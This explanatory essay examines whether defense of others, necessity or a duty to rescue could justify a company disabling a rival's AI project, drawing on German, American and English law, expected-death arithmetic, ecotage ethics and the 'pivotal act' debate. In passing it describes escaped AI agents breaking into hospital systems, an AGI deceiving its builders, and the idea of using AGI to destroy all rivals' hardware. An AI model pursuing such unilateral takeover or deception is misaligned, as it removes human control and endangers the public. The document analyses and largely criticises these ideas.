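# Could defense of others or a duty to rescue justify a company in halting dangerous AI projects?

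## What the law lets a private person do to protect strangers

Criminal law forbids injuring people or damaging their property, but it makes exceptions for emergencies. Three of these exceptions can apply to a private person who protects a stranger. Defense of others permits necessary force against an attacker. Necessity, which American lawyers also call choice of evils, permits an otherwise criminal act when it avoids a greater harm and no lawful alternative exists. Citizen's arrest is a limited power to detain a suspected offender for the police. There is also a duty to rescue, which requires a person to help someone in danger when the risk and burden of helping are reasonable. The usual examples are a street fight or a burning house. Could any of these rules cover a company that disables a rival's AI project because it believes the project endangers everyone?

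The answer depends heavily on what the rival is doing, so it helps to distinguish three cases. In each, one AI developer (the acting company) considers disabling another developer's work (the rival project) to protect the public.

The ongoing-attack case is the most urgent. A rival's AI agents (programs that carry out computer tasks without a person directing each step) are out of its control and are breaking into hospital computers. The acting company can stop them by disabling the project that runs them.

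In the planned-run case, a rival is 30 days from starting a training run, the long computation that produces a new AI model. The acting company estimates a 10% chance that the run will produce a system nobody can stop, and it considers disabling the project before the run begins.

In the all-rivals case, the acting company disables every other leading AI project indefinitely, without waiting to see which are dangerous. Some AI safety writers use the term "pivotal act" for a one-time act of this sort carried out with advanced AI.

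We assume in each case that disabling a project damages property but directly injures nobody. This makes the acting company's position easier morally but complicates it legally, because defense of others, the best known of the rules, is mostly about force against people.

### Justification and excuse

A defendant who admits the act can still argue that the law permitted it, which is a justification, or that it was wrong but he is not to blame for it, which is an excuse.

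The *German Criminal Code*, in the English translation on the federal government's site Gesetze im Internet, separates justification from excuse in two neighbouring sections. Under section 34, a person who averts a present danger from himself or anyone else "is not deemed to act unlawfully" if the interest he protects substantially outweighs the one he harms. Under section 35, a person who commits an unlawful act to save life, limb or liberty "acts without guilt". In the ancient example of an excuse, a drowning sailor pushes another man off the only floating plank after a shipwreck. Nobody thinks the other man had a duty to let go, but many would hesitate to punish the survivor.

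Section 35 also covers only someone who acts to protect himself, a relative or a person close to him. An engineer who thought that a rival's system would kill everyone could meet this requirement, because her own children would be among those in danger. A company acting for the public at large has no relatives or close persons, so its only possible necessity defense under the German text is a justification.

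Whether the act was justified or only excused also determines what other people may lawfully do. Under sections 26 and 27 of the German code, a person who incites or assists an act is punishable only if the act itself was "unlawful". A contractor who helps the company with a justified act therefore can't be punished for helping. If the act is only excused, the contractor may go to prison even if the company's people are not punished.

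Whether an intruder has a justification or only an excuse also affects the target's right to resist. The American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code* (1985) is a template for state legislatures that the Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practitioners, adopted in 1962. By the Institute's own count, it had influenced thirty-four American enactments by 1983. Section 3.11 defines the "unlawful force" that a defender may resist. The definition includes force whose user has only a personal defense, such as duress, youth or lack of mental capacity, but excludes force that the user has a privilege to use. So the rival's security guards could in principle use force on intruding technicians who have an excuse, but not on technicians who have a justification.

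A police officer who arrives while someone is using force to protect a stranger should stop him if the act is merely excused, because an excused act is still wrong, but has no reason to stop him if it is justified. The officer will seldom know which it is. The Model Penal Code leaves that question for trial. Under section 3.04, nobody may use force to resist an arrest that he knows a peace officer is making, even if the arrest is unlawful. At trial, justification is an affirmative defense, and once there is evidence for it, the prosecution must disprove it beyond a reasonable doubt. English law leaves a little more room for resistance. The barrister Oliver Hirsch (2024), in *When are police officers entitled to use force?*, notes that a defendant may argue that he was defending himself against unlawful force by the police. Hirsch thinks this argument may work for someone who reacted by instinct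 to being grabbed, but is less likely to work for anything beyond that. A company that had planned its move for weeks would be doing much more than reacting by instinct.

### Defense of others

The American rule builds on self-defense. Under section 3.04 a person may use force on another when he believes it "immediately necessary" to protect himself against that person's unlawful force "on the present occasion". Section 3.05 extends this to third parties on three conditions:

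- the defender would have been justified in using the same force if the threatened injury had been to himself;
- on the facts as the defender believes them to be, the person in danger would have been justified in using it;
- the defender believes that his intervention is necessary to protect that person.

The defender need not know the person he protects. Older common law largely limited the right to protecting one's own household. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §703-305*, which accompanies a statute modelled on the Institute's text, extends the defense to anyone, whatever the relationship. The attacker, however, must be a person, because section 3.04 covers unlawful force by "such other person". Whether an escaped AI agent qualifies is a separate dispute.

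Under the American Law Institute's Model Penal Code, a defender needs only an honest belief that force is necessary. If he formed that belief recklessly or negligently, however, prosecutors can still charge him with any offense for which recklessness or negligence suffices. Some states require the belief to be reasonable. New Jersey's statute, in Justia's *2023 New Jersey Revised Statutes*, covers only a defender who "reasonably believes" that his intervention is necessary, and the *Pennsylvania Crimes Code* defines "belief" as reasonable belief. These rules concern mistakes of fact. Under section 3.09 of the Model Penal Code, a defender who knows the facts but wrongly thinks that the criminal law forbids what the other person is doing loses the defense.

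England has two overlapping rules. One is the common law of self-defence, which judges developed case by case. The other is section 3(1) of the *Criminal Law Act 1967*, which lets a person use reasonable force "in the prevention of crime" or in making a lawful arrest. The *Criminal Law Act (Northern Ireland) 1967* has an equivalent provision. Prevention of crime covers more than self-defence, since many crimes involve no attack on anyone. Hirsch stresses that anyone can rely on it, not just the police.

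Section 76 of the *Criminal Justice and Immigration Act 2008* sets out how courts should judge the amount of force under both rules, and confirms that self-defence includes defending another person. A court judges the force by the circumstances as the defendant genuinely believed them to be, even if his belief was mistaken and unreasonable. The unreasonableness of the belief counts only as evidence that he did not really hold it. According to the Act's official explanatory notes, the section clarifies the existing law and does not change the reasonable-force test.

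In German law, Section 32 permits "any defensive action which is necessary to avert a present unlawful attack", on oneself or on another. Older translations in the University of Nottingham's *Self-defence* and *Necessity* collections use "imminent" instead of "present", so it would be unwise to rest an argument on the English word. The timing requirement is also contested. In *Self-Defense and Imminence*, the philosopher Uwe Steinhoff would reserve the term self-defense for force against imminent attackers and judge force against other threatening people by different criteria.

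### Damage to property

Read literally, the American sections on defense do not cover any of the three test cases, because sections 3.04 and 3.05 justify force "upon or toward" a person, and the acting company damages machines. The American Law Institute covered property separately, in section 3.10. That section justifies destroying, damaging or interfering with property whenever the same facts would give the defendant a privilege in a civil lawsuit, unless the criminal law deals with the situation specifically or the legislature plainly meant to rule the claim out. A criminal court judging damage to a rival's servers under section 3.10 would therefore have to look at tort law, the law of private claims for compensation.

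English law is less clear about damage to property. Section 76 of the 2008 Act concerns force "against a person". Section 3 of the 1967 Act lacks those words, but the damage must still amount to force, and it may not. BSDGB's *Law Relating to Self Defence*, a guide from a British self-defence organisation, describes the appeal of a man named Blake, who had written on concrete with a marker pen and claimed to be following God's instructions. Blake relied on the Criminal Damage Act 1971, arguing that he meant to protect another's property. The court dismissed his appeal and also held that the writing was not enough to count as force under section 3. BSDGB then asks what would have happened if Blake had used a chisel. A milder act could fall outside a defense that might be available for a more violent one, and a company that disabled a project without physically breaking anything would face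 the same problem.

German law fits best. The phrase "any defensive action" is broad enough to include breaking an attacker's equipment. Under section 228 in LawEuro's *German Civil Code (BGB)*, a person also does not act unlawfully by damaging another's thing to ward off a danger that the thing itself threatens, if the damage is necessary. In the ongoing-attack case, the acting company could argue that the servers running the escaped agents are such a thing. In the planned-run case the machines are not yet doing anything dangerous, and in the all-rivals case some of them may never do so.

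### Necessity

The necessity defense does not require an attacker, and it covers property damage as readily as force, so a company that halted a project would naturally turn to it if defense of others failed. Section 3.02 of the Model Penal Code justifies conduct that the actor believes is necessary to avoid harm to himself or another. But the harm avoided must be greater than the harm that the broken law aims to prevent. The defense is also unavailable if another provision deals with the specific situation or if the legislature plainly meant to exclude the claim.

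The text of section 3.02 allows an actor to rely on his belief that the act was necessary, but not on his belief about which harm is greater. And if a legislature has considered how dangerous AI projects may proceed and has settled the conflict in a statute, a company cannot use section 3.02 to reopen it.

Section 3.02 does not use "immediately", "present" or any other word about time. But a person who was reckless or negligent in bringing about the situation, or in judging that the act was necessary, loses the defense for offenses that require only recklessness or negligence. A company that had helped to start the race it now wants to stop could expect a prosecutor to raise this rule.

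Section 34 of the German code is stricter as written. The danger must be present, there must be no other way to avert it, and the act must be an adequate means of doing so. Most of these defenses also require proportionality. Under English law, disproportionate force is ordinarily not reasonable, while section 34 requires that the protected interest substantially outweigh the one harmed.

### Citizen's arrest and the duty to rescue

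Section 3.07 of the model code and section 3(1) of the English Act regulate the use of force in a lawful arrest, but neither creates a power of arrest. A private person's power to arrest must come from local law, which is why *Self-Defence and the Prevention of Crime*, the CPS's guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales, has a section on civilian powers of arrest. Under section 3.07, the person making the arrest must believe that force is immediately necessary to make it, and must make its purpose known unless the purpose is obvious or there is no reasonable way to do so. A private person may not use deadly force unless he is assisting someone he believes to be a peace officer.

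Section 3.07 also lets a person use force on someone who is about to commit a crime that threatens bodily injury, property damage or a breach of the peace. This is the closest American equivalent to England's prevention-of-crime rule. However, the limits on using force to defend people or property still apply when the force is used to prevent a crime.

Unlike a right to defend others, a duty to rescue punishes people for doing nothing. Common-law countries such as England generally impose no such duty on strangers, but Germany does. Under section 323c of its Criminal Code, a person who fails to help in an accident, a common danger or an emergency faces up to a year in prison or a fine, if the help was necessary and could reasonably be expected of him. Help can reasonably be expected, in particular, when he can give it without substantial danger to himself and without breaching other important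 duties. Because the offense requires intention, a passer-by who does not realize that anything is wrong does not commit it. The section's second paragraph sets the same penalty for obstructing a person who is helping or wishes to help.

| Doctrine | Who may act | Against whom or what | When | On what belief | What it permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense of others | Anyone, with no tie to the victim | A person using unlawful force; in England also a person committing a crime | American model code: when force is immediately necessary on the present occasion. Germany: during a present attack | Model code and England: honest belief. New Jersey and Pennsylvania: reasonable belief | Necessary force on the attacker; under the model code, deadly force only against death, serious injury, kidnapping or rape |
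| Necessity | Anyone | Any person or property, including an innocent owner's | Model code: no time limit in the text. Germany: present danger | Model code: belief that the act is necessary, but the harm avoided must in fact be the greater | An otherwise criminal act that avoids a greater harm |
| Citizen's arrest | A private person with a power of arrest under local law | A suspected offender | When the arrest is lawful and force is immediately necessary | Model code: belief that the force is necessary | Detention for the police, with non-deadly force |
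| Duty to rescue | In Germany, anyone who can reasonably help | Nobody | In an accident, common danger or emergency | Awareness of the emergency | Nothing in terms: it requires help and contains no words that permit harm |

### A stranger stops a stabbing

A woman sees a man stabbing another man outside a station. She has never met either of them. She hits the attacker's arm with a bicycle lock, he drops the knife, and she pins him to the ground until the police come.

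Under the Model Penal Code, a bystander who sees a stabbing needs no connection to the victim to defend him. The stabbing is unlawful force because it is an offense and the victim did not consent to it. It would still be unlawful force if the attacker were thirteen or psychotic, because youth and incapacity are only personal defenses. The victim could use force to defend himself, so the bystander may use it to defend him. The timing requirement is also met because the attack is happening in front of her.

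She believes that nothing less than a blow will stop the attack. Before using deadly force, she would have to try to get the victim to retreat if she knew he could reach complete safety by doing so, for example by stepping through an open door. But he is on the ground and can't simply step away to safety, so this rule doesn't prevent her from striking. Even if her blow counts as deadly force, meaning force that she knows creates a substantial risk of death or serious injury, she may use it because the victim faces the same risk. For the same reason, the blow is proportionate.

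Suppose she has misread the scene, and the "attacker" is an undercover officer using lawful force on a suspect who is violently resisting. Courts once applied the alter-ego rule, which gave a defender only the rights of the person she defended, so she would have lost. The rule was meant to protect plain-clothes officers from attack by strangers who didn't know the facts. The treatise chapter *§ 19.01 General Rule* reports that the overwhelming majority view now lets a defender act on reasonable appearances, largely because of the model code's influence.

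Defense of others no longer applies once the knife is on the ground and the man has given up. Unless she arrests him, she may keep holding him for protection only until she knows she can safely let go. To arrest him, she needs authority under local law, and she must tell him her purpose unless he already understands it. If she had also carelessly injured a passer-by while restraining him, her justification for using force against the attacker would not be a defense to a charge of negligently injuring the passer-by.

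In Germany, a commuter who understood what was happening and had a phone but walked on without calling for help could be guilty under section 323c. He would not have to tackle a man with a knife, because of the danger to himself.

Suppose the woman also throws a parked bicycle into the attacker's path and wrecks it before she reaches him. Defense of others does not justify the damage, because the bicycle's owner has attacked nobody. Section 228 of the German civil code does not apply either, because the bicycle threatened nobody. Necessity easily justifies it, since a life matters far more than a bicycle. But under section 3.01 of the Model Penal Code, a criminal justification does not affect civil remedies, so if tort law gives the owner a claim for the bicycle, he keeps it even if she is acquitted. Similarly, a company acquitted of crimes it was charged with for halting a rival's AI project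 could still face a civil claim for damage to the rival's servers.

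## The argument that anyone may stop a threat to everyone

The woman outside the station did not need official authority to save a man she had never met. The best argument for a company that halts a dangerous AI project starts with her case and changes it gradually.

If the man with the knife is threatening ten people instead of one, the woman may do at least as much to stop him. If she can break the knife instead of hitting his arm, stopping him is easier to justify because nobody gets hurt. If the police are an hour away and nobody else is close enough to help, she can't leave it to someone better qualified. The last change is to replace the knife with a machine that will kill everyone unless somebody disables it, and the woman with a company whose engineers are the only people who can. If none of these changes weakens the permission to intervene, the company may disable the machine.

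The philosopher Alexander Arridge defends the starting point on moral rather than legal grounds in *Should We Blow Up a Pipeline?* (2023). He writes about ecotage, the destruction of property for environmental ends, but begins with a street attack. Bob jumps out at you and will certainly break your arm unless you break his little finger. You do not wrong Bob by breaking it, because his culpable attack has made him liable to defensive harm, meaning he has lost his usual claim against that much injury. His liability depends on him and what he is doing, not on who breaks the finger. Arridge therefore sees no good reason why it should help to justify self-defense but not defense by a passer-by.

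He does allow that defending someone else may also require that the victim consent, or at least not refuse. Nobody can ask eight billion people for consent, and some would refuse, such as the rival's own staff or a patient who hopes that its next system will find a cure. Their refusal can hardly oblige everyone else to go without defense. But unlike someone defending the woman at the station, the company would be protecting some people against their will.

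When the danger is certain, the number of victims matters little, because the law already lets a defender use deadly force to save one life. The number matters more when the danger is uncertain, because a great many possible victims can make up for a small probability. A company that puts the danger at 10% relies heavily on the number of possible victims.

In *Eco-sabotage as Defensive Activism* (2024), Dylan Manson argues that sabotage can literally be an act of defense. His central idea is that a defender can break the weapon instead of harming the attacker. Environmental destruction nearly always involves some object, such as a pipeline, so a defender can stop it by damaging the object and has almost no reason to use force against a person. An AI training run depends on machines in the same way.

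Unlike an attacker's knife, though, a data centre may have other users. Chong-Ming Lim (2023), in *The Legitimate Targets of Political Resistance*, argues that defensive resistance should be aimed at the harmful activities of people who are responsible for an injustice. He leaves open which property is a legitimate target, partly because people with no responsibility may use and depend on it. The rival may rent its machines from someone else, and the same building may hold a hospital's records.

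Arridge's version also requires a culpable wrongdoer. He argues that the big oil companies qualify because they have long known that their activities were extremely harmful and avoidable. A rival AI developer has also heard the warnings and could postpone its training run. But a run that hasn't started has harmed nobody, while the oil companies' emissions are already doing harm. Whether merely imposing a risk makes someone an aggressor is a separate dispute.

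### Eight hundred million expected deaths

Take the company's 10% estimate in the planned-run case, and assume that a system nobody can stop would kill everyone. The calculation is short:

0.10 × 8,000,000,000 people = 800,000,000 expected deaths

The other side of the comparison is property damage. Suppose the company would wreck $10 billion worth of machines. That comes to $12.50 for each expected death, and few people would think that too much to spend to save a life.

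The number of expected deaths is the number of people who could die multiplied by the probability that they will. The company estimates a 90 percent chance that the run kills nobody and a 10 percent chance that it kills everyone, so nobody is predicting 800 million deaths. The calculation assumes that this gamble is equal to 800 million certain deaths, and it makes several other assumptions.

The 10% is the company's own estimate of the chance of a system nobody can stop, and such a system might not kill everyone. A book review in Lawfare, an American online magazine on law and national security, describes the thesis that advanced AI would kill everyone as unproven. If only a quarter of such systems would do so, expected deaths fall to 200 million. That is still enormous, so a defender of the argument can accept a somewhat lower estimate.

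He can less easily afford to give up the assumption that disabling the project makes the danger go away. What matters is the difference that the company makes:

expected deaths prevented = 8 billion × (risk if it does nothing − risk if it acts)

"Risk" here must mean the chance that anyone's AI kills everyone, because who built the AI makes no difference to the victims. Suppose this risk is 10% if the company does nothing.

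| Risk if the company acts | Expected deaths prevented |
|---|---|
| 0% | 800 million |
| 5% | 400 million |
| 9% | 80 million |
| 10% | None |
| 11% | None, and 80 million more expected deaths |

The outcome in the last row is a real possibility, because the rival might rebuild in a hurry and skip its safety tests, or other developers might speed up before somebody disables them too.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, thinks that stopping a single company would change very little. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), which rejects private violence, he argues that if a government ruined one AI company, the others would buy the chips it no longer needed. In his view, closing down 5% of AI research would only delay everyone's death slightly, not save 5% of the victims. By contrast, he says, blocking one coal-fired power plant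 keeps that plant's carbon dioxide out of the air.

The calculation also leaves out harms other than property damage. By the company's own estimate, the run had a 90% chance of producing a system people can control, and some people would have benefited from that system. Halting the run might also injure someone or lead the rival to retaliate.

Even with all these corrections, weighing expected deaths against property damage can still favour breaking machines, and this ought to worry anyone who relies on such calculations. A one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, which outweighs a large amount of property damage. Almost any AI developer could assign that chance to almost any competitor, and the competitor could do the same in return. Because the acting company also builds advanced AI, if a 10% estimate entitles it to disable a rival's project, a rival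 that puts the company's next run at 10% may disable that run. The law of defense, as written, avoids this result because it also requires that the other side be using unlawful force and that a response be immediately necessary, and neither requirement gets weaker as the number of possible victims grows.

### From one run to every rival

If another developer would soon repeat the cancelled run, the company would naturally consider stopping all its rivals, as in the all-rivals case. Yudkowsky (2022) gave the reasoning behind such a pivotal act in *AGI Ruin*, which concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. He wrote that GPUs, the chips that train AI, are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms, so two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be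 able to as well. Building something weak and safe wouldn't solve the problem, since it wouldn't stop the others. He concluded that while only one or a few developers have AGI, they must use it to prevent everyone else from building one that destroys the world.

His usual example was burning all GPUs. He said he did not actually advocate this and had chosen it as a mild overestimate of how powerful the act would have to be. The passage is about what an AI would have to be able to do and how well its builders would have to control it. He does not argue there that a company has the right to do such a thing.

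Yudkowsky's description also shows that a pivotal act is far more dangerous than breaking a knife. He compared an AI capable of one to a nuclear core, which melts down unless its designers have built in the right safeguards and somebody maintains them. In the same essay he said he would accept such an AI if it had less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. A chance just under 50% of killing a billion people amounts to nearly 500 million expected deaths, all caused by the defender. That risk is reasonable for someone who thinks, as Yudkowsky does, that everyone will otherwise almost certainly die. For a company that puts the danger at 10%, those deaths would offset more than half of the 800 million lives it could expect to save.

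Also in 2022, the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who had heard the argument for a pivotal act from dozens of people, set it out in three steps:

1. AGI could cause human extinction unless its builders align it very carefully with human values.
2. If the first group to build a safe AGI lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI that causes extinction.
3. Therefore, the first group should use its AGI to destroy the other projects' hardware.

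Critch accepts the first step, and also the second, except that he would say "the world lets" instead of "the group lets". That change points to his main objection, which is that the conclusion follows only if the group that builds AGI has to do everything itself. A developer will probably build other things that surprise people long before it has AGI. It can show these to influential outsiders who had doubted that such capabilities were possible or worrying, and those outsiders can help bring in regulation.

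He thinks humanity should develop ways to shut down AI hardware in an emergency, for example if an AGI has escaped onto the internet or a country is building one irresponsibly. But he opposes AI developers planning to do it themselves. Sending an AGI to destroy other people's property is dangerous because the AGI may be deceiving its own builders. He also thinks the plan would do harm for years before anyone carried it out. Rivals would find out about it, because employees change jobs and talk. Those rivals would fear for their property and their own safety, so they would race harder and take more risks.

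Critch thinks the company would suffer too. It would have to recruit people who could tolerate an adversarial stance toward the rest of the world, and other institutions would not want to work with them. As the staff grew, they would begin to suspect each other of disloyalty to the plan. If they gained the power to carry it out, they would feel pressure to act quickly, before competitors could defend themselves.

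A law that let AI developers disable projects they judged dangerous would spread the fear that Critch describes, even among developers who had no intention of disabling a competitor's project. Developers plan years ahead, and each would know that its competitors might lawfully disable its work. The woman at the station, by contrast, had no plan for responding to a stabbing, and her acquittal would not change how anyone prepares for the next one.

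Several readers replied that governments would ignore the evidence. One pointed to gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous to study them. The world had not banned it, even though everyone understands why a plague is frightening, no giant industry depends on the research, and there had been plenty of alarming demonstrations and proposed rules. This reader saw no reason to expect governments to do better with AI, where the danger is harder to see and the profits are much larger. The reader granted that planning a pivotal act has drawbacks, but thought it far more likely to succeed than trying to get all the major governments to act together. Another reader doubted this. He wrote that after a pivotal act, every government would regard the company as an enemy and could rebuild the chip factories, so the company would have to be able to defeat their armies.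 A year later, the first reader conceded that governments had moved marginally closer to stopping AI development, although there was still no ban.

The comparison with gain-of-function research is fairly good evidence that governments are slow to ban a whole field. It is weaker evidence that they would be slow in the planned-run case, where a leading developer would ask them to halt one identified project on a known date.

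Not all of these writers support private force. Critch opposes it, and Yudkowsky wants governments to stop AI by law. *You can't trust violence* (2026) is by an advocate who thinks AI companies are recklessly endangering everyone, but it denounces attacks on them and counts attacks on property as violence. The fullest defense of sabotage comes from philosophers writing about the climate.

### The planned run under Manson's conditions

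Manson holds sabotage to five conditions from just war theory, the branch of ethics that deals with when and how states may fight: just cause, a reasonable chance of success, proportionality, necessity, and discrimination between legitimate and illegitimate targets. Saboteurs must also be able to justify the act publicly by appealing to values that their fellow citizens have no right to reject. He sets strict conditions because he assumes that, unless something outweighs these objections, sabotage is wrong both because it is illegal and because it usually destroys property.

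Manson's main example is Jessica Reznicek and Ruby Montoya, who in 2017 claimed responsibility for damaging the Dakota Access Pipeline, an American oil pipeline, and the machinery used to build it. The group Stop Fossil Fuels estimates that they did about $6 million of damage and delayed the oil by two months. Reznicek received eight years in prison and Montoya six. He thinks one can make a case for what they did, but not a straightforward one.

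A threat to human rights, above all the right to life, can provide just cause. He says the case is strong if someone can trace a particular death to a particular source of emissions. It may be weaker if the link is an increased risk with "a high likelihood of a rights violation". The planned run does not fit even the weaker description, because the company thinks the run will probably be harmless. The company would have to argue that a small chance of killing everyone is as good a cause as a high chance of killing someone. That is plausible. Most people already think this way about a neighbour who stores explosives in his cellar, although they would call the fire department rather than break in.

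Manson also requires a reasonable chance of success, because "futile defense is no defense at all", and whether a saboteur has one depends on her goal. Reznicek and Montoya had no chance of stopping climate change, but if they meant to hold back this pipeline's oil, they did well. Stop Fossil Fuels calculates that they stopped 30 million barrels, and they caused about as long a delay as thousands of other protesters had together. The acting company could probably stop this run on this date, but it is much less likely to prevent anyone from ever building an unstoppable system, which is what the eight billion people need.

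Manson suggests that a single act of sabotage can also count as a necessary part of a promising longer strategy. The company could similarly argue that a delay buys time for legislation. But every barrel of oil kept in the ground does some good even if the strategy fails. If Yudkowsky is right that AI is different, a delay alone only postpones the deaths, so the company needs a credible plan for using the months it gains.

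Defensive harm must be proportionate to the harm it prevents. Breaking someone's leg to stop a pinch is disproportionate even if nothing else would stop it, but breaking machines to save lives is not. Lim distinguishes narrow proportionality, which covers only harm to people who are liable to it, from wide proportionality, which covers harm to everyone. The planned-run case passes the narrow test if the rival is liable at all. The wide test is harder to pass because it includes side effects. Manson worries that sabotage may turn the public against a cause, encourage people with worse motives and give the authorities an excuse to restrict civil liberties.

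Writers on AI safety expect these effects to be serious. *You can't trust violence* predicts that terrorism against AI's supporters would discredit the safety movement, turn AI into a national-security matter, and so make international cooperation much harder. It adds that attacks on property can escalate, because owners may use proportionate force to defend it. *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* predicts that if attackers harmed a laboratory's employees, their colleagues would unite and treat safety advocates as enemies. These are only forecasts, and a shutdown that injured nobody might cause less anger. It might also cause more, because the company responsible would be a competitor that stood to gain from the delay.

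Arridge doubts that sabotage generally backfires. He cites the argument that violence against property, or a credible threat of it, helped the women's suffrage, anti-apartheid and civil rights movements by making their peaceful wings look moderate. On that theory, an attack on a data centre could make a legislated pause look moderate. Manson agrees that activists shouldn't always do what is popular, but he objects to acts that will predictably lead to more and worse violations of human rights, which for AI would include an act that made other developers race.

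Necessity is the hardest condition for the planned-run case to meet. Manson says you may not break a man's chainsaw to save a tree if he would put it down when you asked. When a danger is not imminent and non-violent means have a reasonable chance of working, the defender should use them. Sabotage comes closer to being necessary as those means run out and the danger approaches. Thirty days is too short to pass a law in most countries, but it is long enough to contact the rival, brief a regulator, ask a court for an order or publish the evidence. Reznicek and Montoya could at least say that they had tried public hearings, petitions, boycotts and hunger strikes.

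If everything else failed, the company would still have to choose the least destructive step that would work. In 2016, five activists known as the Valve Turners warned the operators of four pipelines and then closed the emergency valves. Manson prefers their approach to burning equipment, but he notes that valves are much easier to reopen than pipelines are to repair.

Arridge would be more lenient. He imagines an attacker so ticklish that you could stop him by tickling his cheek with a feather. You have no way of knowing this, so you hit him hard. A strict rule of necessity would permit only the feather. Arridge thinks this is unfair to the victim, and he would allow the harsher response when the gentler one is much less likely to succeed or when the victim can't be expected to think of it. He suggests that peaceful climate protest may be like the feather, and a company might say the same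 about a letter to a regulator. But the company knows it could write to a regulator, so it can only argue that the letter is much less likely to work. And in Arridge's example the hard blow is almost certain to work, whereas disabling one project may not prevent the catastrophe.

Companies can also be part of the reason lawful means fail. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* points out that Altman, the head of OpenAI, urged people to work within the democratic process even though his company had lobbied against attempts to regulate AI, including California's bill SB 1047. An activist could cite this lobbying as evidence that lawful means are failing, but a developer with a similar record could hardly do so, because it would have helped cause the failure.

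Discrimination is the condition that most favors the company. Manson holds that property is a legitimate target and people are not. If nobody could defend this limit, he would rule out sabotage altogether rather than legitimize murder. The planned-run case involves no direct injury, but the company would still have to find out whose work was running on the machines and whether anyone's safety depended on it.

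### Overriding a democratic decision

If the planned run is legal, disabling it means overriding the law. One objection is that citizens of a democracy should settle their disagreements through fair procedures, and a saboteur who stops a lawful project forces her own moral views on everyone else. Manson is sympathetic to this objection but replies that some values are not merely personal. If the law permits violations of basic human rights, he argues, a majority vote does not justify them, and someone who protects those rights is relying on a value that nobody is entitled to reject. He therefore thinks that the human right to life can support sabotage, but that the claim that animals have an equal right to life cannot, because too many people disagree with it.

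The acting company seems to pass this test, since it too is defending the right to life. The rival agrees that human lives matter but denies that the run endangers them, and may put the chance of disaster at one in a million. Manson's test excludes eccentric values but not eccentric probabilities. This matters less for climate change, where the link between emissions and harm is a matter of public science. With an AI system that doesn't exist yet, the two companies disagree mostly about the probability. If the company acted on its own 10%, it would be forcing a private estimate, though not a private morality, on everyone else.

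Critch's proposal would help with this, because if the company showed its evidence to outsiders and they also estimated about 10%, the estimate would no longer be private. But some of those outsiders might have the legal power to halt the run, and if they used it, the company would not need to act. That would leave private force only for cases in which the evidence is good enough to convince the public and the authorities still do nothing for 30 days. Private force is much easier to justify in the ongoing-attack case, because anyone can check whether a hospital's computers are under attack, and patients may be in danger before any official has time to respond.

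## The argument from necessity, and how courts have received it

Defense of others fits badly even while the rival's AI agents are breaking into the hospital's computers, because the intruder is software and its developers, who may be trying to stop it, have not attacked anybody. Necessity does not require an attacker, so the acting company would not need to prove that its rival had done anything wrong.

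This makes the defense easier to claim but harder on people who lose property in someone else's emergency. Those people may be entirely innocent, so judges have kept the defense narrow. Courts have accepted it much more readily in cases of fire or storm than in cases where people broke the law to prevent a danger that the authorities were willing to tolerate.

### A house, a dock and a cabin

In December 1849, as a fire spread through San Francisco, John Geary, the town's alcalde, or chief magistrate, had a house in its path blown up to stop it. The owners, who had been carrying out their goods, sued Geary personally for what they could have saved with more time. They won at trial, but the Supreme Court of California reversed the judgment in *Surocco v. Geary* (1853). It traced the right to destroy property in a fire to "the natural rights of man", which people have even without a government,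 and held that someone who acts in good faith and under apparent necessity does not have to pay. The court stated the right in terms that would cover anyone, not only public officials like Geary.

The court also required the defendant to show the necessity clearly. Geary could do so because the house would have burned anyway, and the owners lost little when he blew it up except the time they needed to empty it. The rival in the planned-run case stands to lose much more, since even the acting company thinks the run would probably have done no harm.

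*Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910) concerned a steamship, the Reynolds, that had finished unloading at a dock in Duluth when a violent storm made it unsafe to leave. No tug could come for the ship, so the crew kept it tied up and replaced the ropes as they wore through. Wind and waves threw the ship against the dock and did $500 in damage. The Minnesota Supreme Court agreed that the crew had acted prudently, but it still made the shipping company pay because the crew had deliberately saved the ship at the dock owners' expense.

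Two years earlier, in *Ploof v. Putnam* (1908), Vermont's highest court had let a family sue a dock owner whose servant untied their sloop during a storm. The family had tied up at his private dock on Lake Champlain to escape the storm, and they were hurt when it drove the sloop ashore. So a person with a right of necessity can use it against the owner's will, and an owner who interferes may have to pay for the consequences. If the acting company had such a right, the rival might be liable for keeping it out.

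Philosophers usually discuss the problem through an example from Joel Feinberg's 1978 article on euthanasia and the right to life. A hiker caught in a mountain blizzard breaks a window to get into a locked cabin and shelters there for three days, eating the owner's food and burning his furniture to keep warm. Feinberg thought that she was plainly justified but still owed the owner for what she had used, because he never lost his right to the cabin. She infringed that right, but with good reason. An attacker who is liable to defensive harm has no such right against that harm, so he is not owed compensation for it.

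On Feinberg's account, the acting company could say that it respects its rival's rights and will pay for infringing them. If it destroyed $10 billion worth of machines, it would owe $10 billion under the rule in *Vincent*, and perhaps compensation for the delay as well, but nothing under *Surocco*.

American tort law usually reconciles the two cases according to whom the defendant was protecting. A person who damages someone else's property must pay for it if he was saving his own, but not if he was averting a disaster for the whole community. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), a summary of the case law, gives people a privilege to damage another's movable property when they reasonably believe this is necessary to avoid a public disaster. Under the Model Penal Code, this privilege could also help a defendant in criminal court.

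A company claiming to avert a public disaster would also be disabling a competitor, and a rule that let it do so without paying damages would invite abuse. Requiring damages would be a rough test of sincerity. A company that believed its own 10% estimate should be willing to pay $12.50 for each expected death. Some insincere companies would also pay, since a few months' lead over a competitor might be worth more than the damages.

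### What a defendant has to prove

California judges now explain necessity to juries with a standard instruction called CALCRIM 3403. The defendant must prove that:

- she acted in an emergency to prevent significant bodily harm or evil to herself or someone else;
- she had no adequate legal alternative;
- her acts did not create a greater danger than the one she avoided;
- she actually believed that the act was necessary;
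- a reasonable person would also have believed it necessary;
- she did not substantially contribute to the emergency.

The last requirement is a problem for a company that helped start the race, which is a separate dispute. Unlike the Model Penal Code, California makes the defendant prove necessity, though only by showing that each requirement is more likely than not met.

The company would not have to show that catastrophe was more likely than not, since a smell of gas can be an emergency even though most leaks don't end in an explosion. But it would have to convince a jury that an emergency already existed when it acted, and a training run due to start in 30 days is not obviously one.

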